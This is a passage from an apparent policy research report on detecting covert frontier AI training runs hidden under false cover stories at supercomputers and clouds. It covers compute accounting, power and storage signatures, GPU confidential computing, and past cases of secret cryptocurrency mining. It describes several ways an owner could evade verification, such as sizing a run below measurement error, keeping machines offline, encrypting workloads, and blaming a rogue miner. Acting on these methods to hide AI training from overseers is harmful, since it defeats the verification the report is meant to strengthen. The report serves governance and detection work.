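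Restricted access also keeps staff from learning a job's purpose. Slurm users can normally look up each other's jobs, but administrators can block this so that only they and operators can see everyone's jobs. Honest centers often have reason to do so, since their users may be competitors or may work with medical data. Baker and colleagues list the staff who oversee or manage a cluster among those who would know about an undeclared use of it, so a verifier would most want to interview these staff.

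Bills contain even less detail. A department head may receive one monthly total for science, without separate figures for chemistry and physics. If the covert run uses an account under science, the total is still accurate, so nobody in the finance office has to falsify it.

Baker and colleagues propose letting staff check such figures without making them public. The owner would load its declarations, including how much computing each project received, onto a computer that representatives of both sides supervise. Employees could read the entries related to their own work, out of sight of the representatives, and tell the verifier about any that look wrong. For example, a climate scientist could report never having heard of a climate project listed as using 4 million hours.

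### Records that would still disagree

A false label leaves the measured entries unchanged, and the verifier can compare them with what the declared program normally does. Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Minos*, measured the power use of 18 common GPU programs. One of them, a simulation called LSMS, leaves an AMD MI300X GPU close to its idle draw of 170 watts most of the time, because only one step of the calculation runs on the GPU. Suppose that a training job bears this program's name and keeps the same GPUs at about 700 watts:

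2,000 GPUs × 170 watts × 24 hours ≈ 8 megawatt-hours

2,000 GPUs × 700 watts × 24 hours ≈ 34 megawatt-hours

The recorded gap would be smaller than this fourfold difference because LSMS also has short bursts of high power and Slurm's figure includes the other parts of each node. The comparison would also be less useful for a simulation that keeps its GPUs busy.

Storage use provides another check. Each checkpoint of the 671-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculations is about 8 terabytes, so saving one every hour for 90 days would write about 17 petabytes. Climate simulations save checkpoints too, but their size depends on the simulation's resolution, which a climate scientist can state in advance. Simulations also produce results that somebody analyzes. A project that writes petabytes, keeps little of the data and has no users reading it doesn't look like climate research.

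Restarts are less specific. If each chip fails once a year, the rate that Google's researchers called aggressive, any program running on 2,000 chips for 90 days would have about 490 failures. But if hundreds of restarts all belong to the same job, the center has run one continuous calculation for three months, which would contradict a claim that the project ran many short forecasts.

Some centers also track software use. XALT, an open-source tool, records which programs and libraries jobs use, mainly so that the center knows what to support. A weather center that forecasts with neural networks has good reason to use AI libraries, but an ocean project that never runs ocean-modeling code would be harder to explain.

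Grant allocations and cost reports are harder for the operator to change because other people hold copies. If a funding agency awarded a project 300,000 GPU-hours and the scheduler charged it for 4 million, the agency's paperwork shows the difference. This check works best at a center with outside funders. A private company that allocates its own computing may have no such paperwork, and a state that runs both the center and the funding agency could change both sets of records.

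### Three ways to account for the computing

All these comparisons start from a particular job, whereas compute accounting is used to check whether the declared jobs explain the whole cluster's activity. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips rather than electricity, water or staff because high-end AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space. Many activities use electricity, and some data centers need almost no cooling water.

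They describe three methods, all of which need sensors that the owner can't alter. Before using any of them, the verifier must confirm that the declared work took place, for example by rerunning samples.

| Method | How the verifier estimates total use | What the declared work accounts for | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient execution | Counts the hours in which chips were active | The hours that an efficient owner would have needed | The best achievable utilization |
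| Estimate operations from power | Converts power readings into operations | The declared operations, plus an allowance for repeated ones | Operations per unit of energy, and how many operations the program repeats |
| Match physical signatures | Counts the hours in which chips were active | The hours whose readings match the expected pattern | Whether the expected pattern is right, and whether other work could produce it |

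The formula for efficient execution is:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

An H100 can do about 3.6e18 operations in an hour at its peak. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s does only AI work, its meters record 20 million active GPU-hours in 90 days, and its owner declares work that comes to 2.16e25 operations. The result depends heavily on the utilization that the verifier assumes:

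2.16e25 ÷ (3.6e18 × 0.30) = 20 million GPU-hours

2.16e25 ÷ (3.6e18 × 0.40) = 15 million GPU-hours

At 30% utilization, the declared work explains all the GPU-hours, but at 40% it leaves 5 million unexplained, enough for 2,000 GPUs to train around the clock for all 90 days. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, so the verifier can't rely on a typical figure. They advise estimating high to leave a violator little room, but this could make an honest owner with inefficient software look guilty. The verifier could help such an owner improve its software, and the owner might pay for the help because its power bills would fall.

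The power method is sensitive to how much energy an operation takes, which varied about 25-fold in measurements by Kimpson and colleagues. Training is also harder to check because chips often recalculate intermediate results that would take too much memory to store, so they do more operations than the model needs. If an honest run does 1.2 operations for each necessary one and the verifier doesn't allow for repetition, a sixth of its operations will look undeclared. An agreement could forbid repetition, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so the method suits clusters that claim to do only inference.

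To match signatures, the verifier has to know what meter readings the declared work should produce. It could run the same work on similar chips in a small cluster that both sides have secured, or calculate the expected pattern. Baker and colleagues recommend research on whether an owner could make a workload use fewer chip-hours than it appears to need while keeping its signature.

The methods work better in combination. A software change that lets an owner reach higher utilization than the verifier thought possible may also alter the signature. More detailed metering also reduces the error. A few standard meters can cover a building, but the verifier then has to subtract the power that cooling and networks use.

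The scheduler's log is the owner's own account of when each node was busy. If the log lists 2,000 GPUs as out of service for repairs while their meters show full load, the verifier has found a contradiction without having to estimate utilization.

### What a financial audit can find

Running 2,000 H100s for 90 days would cost an outside customer $8.6 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that Baker and colleagues use, and an auditor could look for that payment. When the owner uses its own cluster, there may be no payment to find, because it has already bought the chips and would employ the technicians anyway. Apart from wages, the main running cost is electricity. At 1 kilowatt per GPU, the run would use about 4.3 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about $350,000 at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the covert run displaces other jobs, it adds little to the electricity bill, because those jobs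 would have used electricity too.

Baker and colleagues' list of who would know about each type of violation fits this pattern. For a hidden cluster, which somebody has to buy, it includes finance, procurement and legal staff. For an undeclared use of a known cluster, it includes researchers, officials and the staff who manage the cluster, but not the finance department. An audit therefore helps most against invented customers and secret purchases. It can also turn up costs that don't fit the declared purpose, such as dozens of language-model engineers on a weather center's payroll. Auditors have much less to find when an owner reassigns its existing chips and staff.

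### A fifth of a supercomputer

A supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs is medium-sized. Three of the US Energy Department's machines have between 37,000 and 64,000 each, according to Jain and colleagues. In 90 days it offers:

10,000 GPUs × 24 hours × 90 days = 21.6 million GPU-hours

A covert run on 2,000 of the GPUs would use 4.32 million GPU-hours, or 20%. If the chips perform like H100s at 35% utilization, the run would total 5.4e24 FLOP, a little over half the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

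No supercomputer is completely full. Suppose users normally get 85% of the GPU-hours, or 18.4 million. If 2,000 GPUs are diverted, the remaining 8,000 can supply at most 17.3 million, so users would lose at least 1.1 million GPU-hours even if the remaining GPUs were never idle. If those GPUs stay 85% busy, users would lose 3.7 million.

This should change the allocations first. If the center had promised 300,000 GPU-hours to each of 60 projects, the larger loss would equal the full allocations of 12 projects. Either some projects would end the period with hours they couldn't use, or the center would award fewer in the next round. The cover project would also stand out, because it would have used more than 14 times as many GPU-hours as an ordinary one. Whoever approves allocations would have had to approve that usage, unless someone bypassed them.

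Users would notice longer waits because they would submit 18.4 million GPU-hours of work over 90 days and the remaining GPUs could run only 17.3 million. The resulting backlog would take more than five days to clear. Slurm records how long each job waited, and users who miss deadlines write to the help desk. Their complaints are useful evidence because these users have no part in the cover story and want an explanation. The center might tell them that an urgent government project has priority, which may be true, and the verifier can ask to see that project.

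Publications would appear too late to help during the run, since a paper often comes out a year or more after the computing behind it. The number of papers per GPU-hour also varies widely between fields. Publications are more useful afterward, for checking whether a project that used 4 million GPU-hours ever published anything.

Allocations and waiting times can reveal covert training only if it takes GPU hours that users previously had. If outside users of a new 10,000-GPU supercomputer have never had access to more than 8,000 of its GPUs, training on the other 2,000 won't reduce their allocations or lengthen their waits. The verifier then has to ask what those 2,000 GPUs are for and use compute accounting to test the answer.

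A run a tenth of the size, on 200 GPUs, would use 432,000 GPU-hours, or 2% of the total. The remaining 9,800 GPUs could do all the users' usual work by being busy 86.7% of the time instead of 85%, so no user would need to lose hours. The cover project would use about as much as one and a half ordinary projects. In the AI-only cluster of the earlier calculation, the verifier would miss the run if its estimate of utilization were wrong by 0.7 percentage points. Baker and colleagues cite a report by Meta that its throughput while training Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day, so the weather could produce a difference of similar size.

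On this machine, such a run would use only 5.4e23 FLOP, about as much as training the Covenant model took. In the example of 100,000 accelerators, the same 2% is 2,000 chips, which could deliver 9.1e24 FLOP in 150 days, just below the EU threshold.

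## What GPU confidential computing hides from a cluster's operator

A scheduler's log can list a training run as an ocean simulation, but an administrator with full access to an ordinary server can check what the job is. She can open its files, read its program and copy the model out of memory. The fifth premise of the argument for a successful cover story is that the owner can keep such administrators from seeing what a job contains. Confidential computing might do this, since it is designed to let customers rent machines without trusting the people who run them.

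### How the protection works

Nvidia describes its confidential computing design only in outline, and much of the software is secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) by intercepting messages between the software and an H100 and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents.

1. The server's main processor sets up a confidential virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the server's administrators can't obtain, and the customer's program runs inside it.
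2. The GPU restarts in confidential mode. It loads only firmware, the chip's own control software, that Nvidia has signed. A firewall then stops the rest of the server from looking inside, and the GPU and the virtual machine agree on encryption keys.
3. The GPU proves to the customer's software that it is a genuine Nvidia chip running approved firmware. This is attestation.
4. The virtual machine encrypts the program and data and leaves them in ordinary memory, where the GPU collects them. Anyone who controls the server can read this memory but finds only encrypted data.
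5. The GPU decrypts everything into a protected region of its own memory and computes there. It encrypts the results before sending them back.

To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million control fields through which a server can address an H100. In normal mode, 7.94% of them returned a value, compared with only 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, in confidential mode. Nvidia has not published what those 1,042 fields contain.

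Attestation relies on a secret key that the factory burns into each chip. The GPU signs a report containing hashes, short fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The customer's software checks the signature through a chain of five certificates, the last of which is Nvidia's. It also checks with an Nvidia service that the certificates are still valid, and compares the hashes with reference values from another Nvidia service. If everything matches, the customer can safely send the model.

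### How many chips it covers and what it costs

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as the first GPU family with such a protected mode. The mode needs an Intel or AMD main processor with a matching feature. At first, a virtual machine could include only one protected GPU. Nvidia later added a mode that covers eight GPUs and the four switches between them but leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory either, and the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links. Nvidia says its B200 and B300 servers can protect up to eight GPUs together.

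Confidential computing for whole racks was still being rolled out in October 2026. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin rack, from the generation after Blackwell, as a single protected unit of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA says the rack is in full production. But on 21 October, Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing vendor, still listed confidential computing as "expected" on both Vera Rubin and Blackwell racks. NVIDIA announced support for Blackwell racks that same day, through a new mode called Confidential Bare Metal. Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that this mode lets frontier AI developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' clouds.

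*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much confidential computing slows a server with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they were careful to do each pair of runs on the same machine and change only whether the protection was on.

| Workload | Slowdown |
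|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Confidential computing slows data transfer between the CPU and the GPUs, and between GPUs, but hardly slows the arithmetic. Training slows more than well-configured inference because its GPUs exchange more data. With a 10–13% slowdown, a 150-day covert run would take 165 to 170 days.

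A frontier run would probably lose more than that, because it needs many servers. Confidential mode blocks the direct transfers that network cards normally make to and from GPU memory, so traffic between servers has to pass through the processors, at about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU. Training the 671-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculations takes about 8 terabytes of memory. At 183 gigabytes per B200, that means at least 44 GPUs, or six servers, which would exchange data throughout every step. The copies of the model also have to exchange gradients. If each copy runs on 72 GPUs:

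1.34e12 bytes ÷ 72 GPUs ≈ 18.6 gigabytes sent and received per GPU

18.6 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per second ≈ 1.9 seconds in each direction

Transferring the gradients alone could therefore add as much as four seconds to a step that should last ten, though good software would do some of the transfer while the GPUs compute. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, but they expect a coming hardware standard to allow direct transfers within the protected area. A protected rack of 72 GPUs could hold a full copy of the model.

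### What the operator can and cannot see

Suppose that the operator's staff run the servers but don't have the keys to the virtual machines. They can no longer read:

- the model's parameters, or the gradients and other intermediate results of training
- the training data or, in an inference service, users' questions and the model's answers
- the program, including the code that runs on the GPUs
- checkpoints and other files, as long as the software in the virtual machine encrypts them before saving them
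- probably most of the GPU's own counters, because the software that normally reads them now runs inside the virtual machine

The staff can still see:

- how many chips the job uses, of what type, and for how long
- the power that the servers draw
- the volume and timing of traffic between servers and to the outside world
- how much storage the job uses and when it writes to it
- who asked for the machines and, in a commercial cloud, who pays

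An engineer who can't read any of a job's data can still estimate how large a training run it could be from the number of chips it uses and how long it runs. An encrypted checkpoint is as large as a readable one, so regular checkpoints of a large model would still stand out in the storage records. Encryption also leaves the volume of network traffic almost unchanged, so the wide gap between training and inference traffic remains.

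Power draw also remains visible and can reveal training. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode did not increase power draw, and that during training, protected GPUs spent longer waiting for data and so drew less power than unprotected ones. This waiting would probably lengthen the dips in power that mark each training step.

Losing the counters matters more to a verifier, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs readings from inside the chip. In confidential mode, an engineer at the cloud company could probably no longer run such a classifier on a suspicious customer, although probes on the power cables would still work.

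### Independent security analyses

Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data passes between the virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia's software encrypted most commands and bulk data, but left some information about the commands readable, including which were waiting and which had finished. On one route, the time a transfer took revealed roughly how large it was. The researchers, who reported their findings to Nvidia, concluded that someone in control of the server might infer what kind of computing was under way, and in some cases interfere with it.

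The researchers could not judge the route that matters most, which carries customers' programs, models and data, because the software that handles it is closed-source, so they could say only what it should encrypt. They also tested just one H100 at a time, and newer chips and software may behave differently.

*PAGE404* (2026) studied a related protection, which divides one GPU among several customers. On Nvidia's GH200, the chip used in the Alps supercomputer, a customer could tell which language-model workload a neighbor was running with about 90% accuracy. It could also estimate how many tokens the neighbor's model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. The study did not test confidential mode, and a covert trainer that occupies whole GPUs would have no neighbor on the same chip. Still, both studies found that a workload's activity is harder to hide than its contents.

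Neither kind of leak would help an unwitting technician, who has no reason to look for one and probably lacks the skills. A cloud company's security team could use such leaks if it already suspected a customer, but it would learn more with less work from the chip count and the power draw.

### Staff, cloud company and verifier

An owner that runs its own cluster can use ordinary access restrictions to keep most of its staff from seeing a covert training run. A few administrators can still read everything, so the owner has to tell them about the run or hope that they don't look. Confidential computing would allow these administrators to stay unaware. The owner would still need people who know about the run to write the training program, prepare the virtual machines and keep the keys, so confidential computing might reduce the number of people who know by only a handful.

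The larger gain for a covert project is an innocent explanation for why nobody looks at the workload. "The customer's contract requires it" is a normal answer in an honest cloud, and a curious employee would probably accept it. The explanation fits a cloud with a single anonymous tenant or an inference service, because those declared purposes already explain some secrecy. The inference service would lose only about 1–3% of its speed. A weather center would have more trouble explaining the protection.

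Confidential computing also weakens the evidence that staff can give. A technician who can't see what a workload is doing may sincerely say it is inference, but he is only repeating what someone told him. An interviewer can ask how he knows, and then ask about things he can see, such as traffic, storage and power alarms.

In a commercial cloud, the violator may be a customer and the cloud company may be honest. The technology conceals much more in that case, because no one at the company knows about the violation and the company can't open the program even if it becomes suspicious. Confidential Bare Metal may conceal even more, since, as Super Protocol notes, the customer also has to build and secure the server's operating system. The company would then depend on its own meters and switches, and on knowing who its customer is.

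Confidential computing does not stop a verifier with the right to inspect. The owner or its customer holds the keys and can open the virtual machines, so keeping them closed is a choice. If the owner says the keys belong to a tenant, the verifier could ask the tenant. An agreement could require every customer using more than a certain number of chips to answer such requests. An honest owner or tenant may have good reasons not to show its model to a rival government, and attestation could let it prove what it is running without revealing the model.

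### Attestation as evidence for the verifier

Suppose the owner of the example cluster says it serves a chatbot. The owner and the verifier could agree on an inference program after examining its code and confirming that it cannot train. The owner would run the program in confidential mode, and the hardware would sign a statement containing the program's fingerprint. If this matches the fingerprint of the agreed program, the verifier knows which program started on those chips without seeing the model or the users' conversations.

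The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that confidential computing can already support some verification checks, such as a test in which a developer supplies a private model and an evaluator supplies private questions. Both review the code that runs the test, and each learns only the result. The paper adds that this protection is unlikely to be secure against everything a state could do.

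Attestation could also help with small violations, which compute accounting tends to miss. If 2% of the 100,000 chips were training, and the verifier asked 200 chips chosen at random for a signed statement, the chance of picking none of the 2,000 would be:

0.98^200 ≈ 1.8%

This assumes that the verifier has a complete list of the chips, that it makes its request without warning, and that a chip that is training cannot produce a valid statement. The last assumption is the weakest, because the processor's statement covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch and the GPU's covers its firmware and settings, so neither necessarily shows what the virtual machine loaded later. Monfared and colleagues point out that attestation can confirm where a program came from and that it is isolated, but not how it uses the chip. The approved software would therefore have to keep a protected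 log of every program it starts and every model it loads.

Baker and colleagues propose chips that log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. They think checks built into chips could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to check a program's code, or the location of its model and data, when the owner may have written the program to mislead. Owners might also have to replace chips whose security is too weak.

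In an ordinary cloud, confidential computing protects a customer from a company that has little reason to attack its own hardware, but a verifier using attestation would rely on that protection against an owner that has the chips in its own building for months and may have a state's resources. Researchers have published practical physical attacks on such protections, some of them cheap, and Nvidia's design is not meant to defend against advanced physical attacks. A verifier would therefore need to secure the servers physically, with tamper-proof enclosures or in neutral data centers that the parties build and guard together, as the UN board suggests.

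Even if a chip is intact, a verifier has to trust its maker. The certificate chain for Nvidia's GPUs ends at Nvidia's own certificate, and Nvidia runs the services that list invalid certificates and approved firmware. A verifier from China would have to trust that neither Nvidia nor the United States government had arranged for a chip to sign a false statement. An American verifier would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. The verifier would also have to trust Intel or AMD, whichever made the main processor.

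Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop a way to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design. They also call for open designs of the security components, which several states could examine before manufacturers build them into leading chips. The UN board likewise calls for audits by several countries to rule out hidden backdoors, and expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to reach enough of the world's computing. Experts disagree about whether hardware-based verification between states will work. The estimates the board reports range from reaching production at scale in two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, to never reaching it because it is impossible.

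## How unauthorized cryptocurrency mining on supercomputers was found

No treaty that limits AI training is in force, so nobody has a case of covert training to study. The nearest equivalents are incidents in which people secretly mined cryptocurrency on supercomputers, without paying for the hardware or electricity. Like a covert training run, mining keeps processors busy with work outside the machine's declared purpose, and the miner needs an innocent explanation in case anyone asks. Five such incidents became public between 2014 and 2020, two in the United States and the others in Russia, Australia and Europe.

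### A researcher at two American centers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university supercomputers that researchers from elsewhere can also use. In March 2014 its internal watchdog, the NSF Office of Inspector General (2014), reported to Congress that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of this computing at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. According to the office's *Closeout Memorandum* on the case, he was an authorized user who mined with computing time meant for NSF-funded projects.

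One weekend, staff at one of the centers noticed unusual behavior in his account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection immediately and considered whether someone had stolen his login. When they contacted him, he said he had started the processes as part of his research. The center later found that the processes were mining bitcoin.

It also warned the other NSF supercomputing centers, which began checking his activity on their machines. One of them found he had mined bitcoin there too, connecting from his home and office in another state. Both centers then stopped all his processes and froze his accounts and those of his research group. They told his university, which searched its computers and found he had been mining Litecoin, another cryptocurrency, on them.

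"It was part of my research" was a plausible cover story, because authorized users normally run research processes. It failed because the staff checked what the processes were doing and had no reason to protect him. He also claimed to have been testing the computers, but neither university had authorized any tests. Both universities reported that he may have tried to conceal his activity, for example by reaching one supercomputer through a mirror site in Europe. If that was the foreign connection the staff noticed, his attempt to conceal the mining led to its discovery.

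The *Closeout Memorandum* puts his output at about 78 bitcoins and the cost of the computing at more than $152,000. Each coin therefore cost about $1,950 to mine, 15 to 19 times its value of $103 to $128, so the mining made sense only because somebody else was paying for the computing.

The investigators did not find enough evidence of unauthorized access for a criminal prosecution. The NSF suspended the researcher from government funding and proposed a longer ban, and he eventually agreed to a voluntary exclusion and community service.

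### A mining contest at Harvard

The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for 'Dogecoin' Mining Operation* describes an email that James Cuff, the dean in charge of research computing, sent to the university's researchers in February 2014. Somebody at Harvard had set up a mining operation on Odyssey, a research cluster with 14,000 processor cores, to take part in a contest for Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency whose coins were then worth about a tenth of a cent each. Cuff wrote that the operation had consumed "significant resources." Harvard permanently barred the miner from its research computers but did not name them. A Harvard biologist who invested in Dogecoin guessed that many days of mining on Odyssey could have earned hundreds of dollars, or perhaps thousands.

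According to Cuff's email in Softpedia's *The individual behind the mining operation has been banned from research facilities* (2014), his staff did not examine the programs users ran on the cluster and came across the mining while investigating "unexpected behavior."

Harvard's administrators were therefore in much the same position as unwitting staff at a cluster with a cover story. They looked after the machine without knowing what was running on it, and they assumed the work was research. They found the mining because its odd behavior led them to investigate. Cuff's description is too general to show what was odd, and a complaint from another user could have prompted the investigation.

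### A contractor at Australia's science agency

In January 2018, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired a contractor to archive data and support software, and gave him access to its servers and supercomputers to do so. According to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), CSIRO detected "a serious impairment" of its infrastructure and immediately reported it to the police, who searched the man's home in March 2018.

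iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer* reports the magistrate's findings. The contractor installed and ran 2,903 scripts on two supercomputers and earned A$9,422 in just over a month. CSIRO put the cost of the lost capacity at A$76,668, about eight times what he made. He pleaded guilty in February 2020, and in September the court gave him 15 months, to be served in the community, with 300 hours of community service.

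Other organizations used the same machines, including the Royal Australian Navy and a heart research institute, and the magistrate found that the mining had slowed the computers and made their users less productive. The slowdown fits the earlier example of a supercomputer that diverts a fifth of its GPUs. The person responsible at CSIRO couldn't tell the other users that an urgent project had priority.

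### Three employees at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory

Engineers mined cryptocurrency at the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute of Experimental Physics, a closely guarded site in the closed city of Sarov that made the first Soviet nuclear weapon. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*, the institute's supercomputers run on a special network isolated from the internet. In 2018 the institute disclosed an attempt to use its equipment "for personal needs, including so-called mining," but did not say when it happened or how many people were involved.

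ForkLog's *Nuclear Scientists Arrested in Russia for 'Bitcoin Mining Plot'* relays press reports that the scientists were discovered when they tried to connect a supercomputer to the internet, which alerted the security department. The court's press service described a longer scheme, according to Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019), in which one employee worked with two colleagues from May 2017 to mine on unused work computers through the institute's local network.

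Both accounts could be true, in which case the mining may have gone on inside the institute for some time before an outside connection exposed it. At least seven months passed between the start date the court gave and when the institute announced the case, but security staff may have caught the three well before the announcement.

The three men were sentenced in autumn 2019. The Moscow Times (2019) reports that one received three years and three months in a penal colony for offenses that included illegal access to computer information and spreading a harmful virus, and that another received a four-year suspended sentence. The third was fined 450,000 rubles, about $7,000, according to the newspaper's *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019).

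### Intruders in Europe

The miners in Europe were outside attackers. Security Boulevard's *11-Plus Supercomputers Hacked With Cryptominers* (2020) reports that centers across the continent shut down their machines to remove malware, and that the shutdowns delayed research on COVID-19. ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputing service, was still offline days after the attack.

The intruders appear to have used logins stolen from members of universities in Canada, China and Poland who had permission to run jobs on the supercomputers. ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* cites Chris Doman of Cado Security, who found that the intruders apparently took full control of the machines they entered and then installed software to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Doman said there was no official evidence that one group was behind all the break-ins, but similar file names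 and network traces suggested there was.

In one respect these intruders were more like a dishonest owner than the insiders were. They had full control of the machines, so they could change the records, including the ones that administrators rely on. But the staff did not work for them and could switch the machines off.

### How each case came to light

The table lists what is known about the sign that exposed the mining in each case.

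| Case | Who mined, and with what access | Reported scale | Sign that exposed it | Type of sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF-funded centers (reported 2014) | A researcher with a valid account | About 78 bitcoins, over $152,000 of computing | Unusual account behavior with an open connection abroad | Network connection, then a warning from one center to the others |
| Harvard (2014) | An unnamed member of the university | "Significant resources" on a 14,000-core cluster | "Unexpected behavior" on the cluster | Usage anomaly |
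| Sarov (disclosed 2018) | Three employees | Unused work computers, from May 2017 | An attempt to reach the internet, by press accounts | Network connection |
| CSIRO (2018, sentenced 2020) | A contractor with system access | A$9,422 mined, A$76,668 of lost capacity | "Serious impairment" of the infrastructure | Usage anomaly |
| European centers (2020) | Outsiders, apparently with stolen logins | At least 11 supercomputers | Malware on the machines | Security alert |

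Staff first noticed a side effect of the mining, such as a network connection or a slowdown, and then worked out what the program was. Staff who notice a side effect of covert training might not be able to identify the program, especially if the owner has encrypted it.

No colleague is known to have reported any of these miners. Most worked alone or broke in from outside, so few people could have reported them. A covert frontier training run needs more people than a mining scheme. The cases are therefore poor evidence on the last premise of the argument for a successful cover story, that staff who know about the run stay silent.

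### Automatic detection of mining

Researchers have since tried to detect mining automatically. In a 2019 study that Rahman and Tajdari describe as a close forerunner of their own, Gangwal and colleagues looked for covert mining by applying random forests and another standard type of classifier to readings from processors' hardware counters. They predicted that miners might evade detection by mining less intensively, but would lose profit by doing so.

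Rahman and Tajdari compare this to the computing that a covert trainer loses through disguise. A miner who runs at a tenth of full speed to avoid notice earns a tenth as much, which in the CSIRO case would have been less than A$1,000 for a month of risking prison. But a state that wants a frontier model might accept a run that costs twice as much. The loss of profit probably deters miners more than the loss of computing would deter a covert trainer, who would worry more about the extra months during which somebody might find the run.

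Rahman and Tajdari included 36 mining runs among the workloads that their classifier had to tell apart from training. They also cite studies from 2022 and 2025 whose methods could separate machine learning from other computing when nobody was trying to disguise it. Such a classifier would be enough to question a declared purpose such as conventional climate simulation, where large-scale machine learning would be out of place. They also mention a method by Chen and colleagues (2025) that learns what normal readings look like and flags departures from them, without needing examples of the forbidden work. This is closer to what the administrators at Harvard and the NSF-funded center did by eye.

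A detector's owner also decides how easily it raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a cloud company to demand strong evidence before flagging a customer, because false accusations drive honest customers away. They expect a regulator to accept more false alarms in order to catch more covert training. A university that installed a classifier to catch miners would probably demand strong evidence too, so a verifier that later relied on its alarms would see only the most obvious cases.

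### From miners to covert trainers

The mining cases suggest that a cover story would be hard to maintain. Ordinary administrators exposed small operations that their organizers had strong reasons to hide, and a covert frontier run would be far larger. The $158 million run on 22,000 chips in the earlier example would cost roughly a thousand times as much as the computing the NSF researcher used.

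The main weakness of the comparison is that the miners were hiding from the people in charge of the machines, whereas in a covert training project the people in charge are hiding the work from the verifier. They can tell their administrators not to investigate it.

Staff exposed the NSF researcher by noticing something odd in an account, cutting the connection, asking him to explain, checking his explanation and warning other centers. Staff at a covert training cluster could also notice something odd, but they could not safely stop the job, and their own managers would supply the explanation, backed by a project name and an approval. If the program ran under confidential computing, staff could not check what it was doing. Nobody outside would hear about it unless an employee told someone, so a verifier would need to give staff a way to report what they had noticed without having to prove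 that it was training.

The miners at Harvard, CSIRO and the NSF-funded centers deceived the organizations that ran the machines, as a dishonest cloud customer would. Their cases are good evidence about a violator who rents 22,000 chips from an honest cloud company, because the company's staff would be free to investigate and could shut the customer out. They are much weaker evidence about an owner that trains AI in its own building.

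Mining and training also leave different traces on a network. A miner's processors can work separately with little communication between them, but the mining software has to exchange data with the outside world to get work and claim rewards. Those outside connections exposed the NSF researcher and, if the press accounts are right, the employees at Sarov. A cluster needs no such connection while it trains a model, so a covert trainer who keeps the machines offline would avoid being exposed this way.

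Unlike mining, AI training could be exposed by its network traffic, because its chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another. The mining cases don't show whether administrators would notice such traffic. An engineer who manages the switches would almost certainly notice it, but might not find it suspicious if the declared purpose were simulation.

Detection through usage anomalies applies better to covert training, as long as other people share the machine. At CSIRO, the mining slowed down systems that outside organizations relied on. Covert training would do the same on a busy scientific supercomputer, but not on a cluster that has never had other users.

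The cases also suggest a fallback cover story for an owner whose covert training has been partly discovered. Rogue employees do mine on institutional machines, so "one of our technicians was mining" would be a believable explanation for unexplained chip-hours. A verifier can test it by counting coins, as the NSF's investigators did. A real miner can name the currency, and there will be coins and a record of the outside connections. In a proof-of-work currency, the number of coins also roughly indicates how much computing produced them. If the missing chip-hours are worth $150 million and the technician can show only a few thousand dollars in coins, mining doesn't explain them. Heavy traffic between the chips during the same hours would also contradict the story.

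### The miners nobody caught

All five cases became public because somebody noticed the mining, so they cannot show how often miners go unnoticed. If centers catch 90% of secret miners, five known cases would imply fewer than one unknown case. If they catch 50%, there would be about five unknown cases, and if they catch 10%, about 45.

In the NSF case, the researcher mined cryptocurrency on computers at three institutions. According to the *Closeout Memorandum*, the second center and his own university found the mining after the first center had raised the alarm. As far as the record shows, only the first center noticed it independently. The other two might have done so later, and one researcher is too few to estimate a detection rate, but the case is a reason to doubt that secret workloads on shared machines are usually found quickly.

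The speed of detection matters as well as its likelihood. The CSIRO contractor mined for just over a month. If staff discovered a 150-day covert training run that quickly, more than three quarters of the training would remain, and the verifier could stop it. The mining at Sarov may have lasted several months, and a 150-day run could have been nearly finished in that time.

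## Whether assembling training data gives a covert project away

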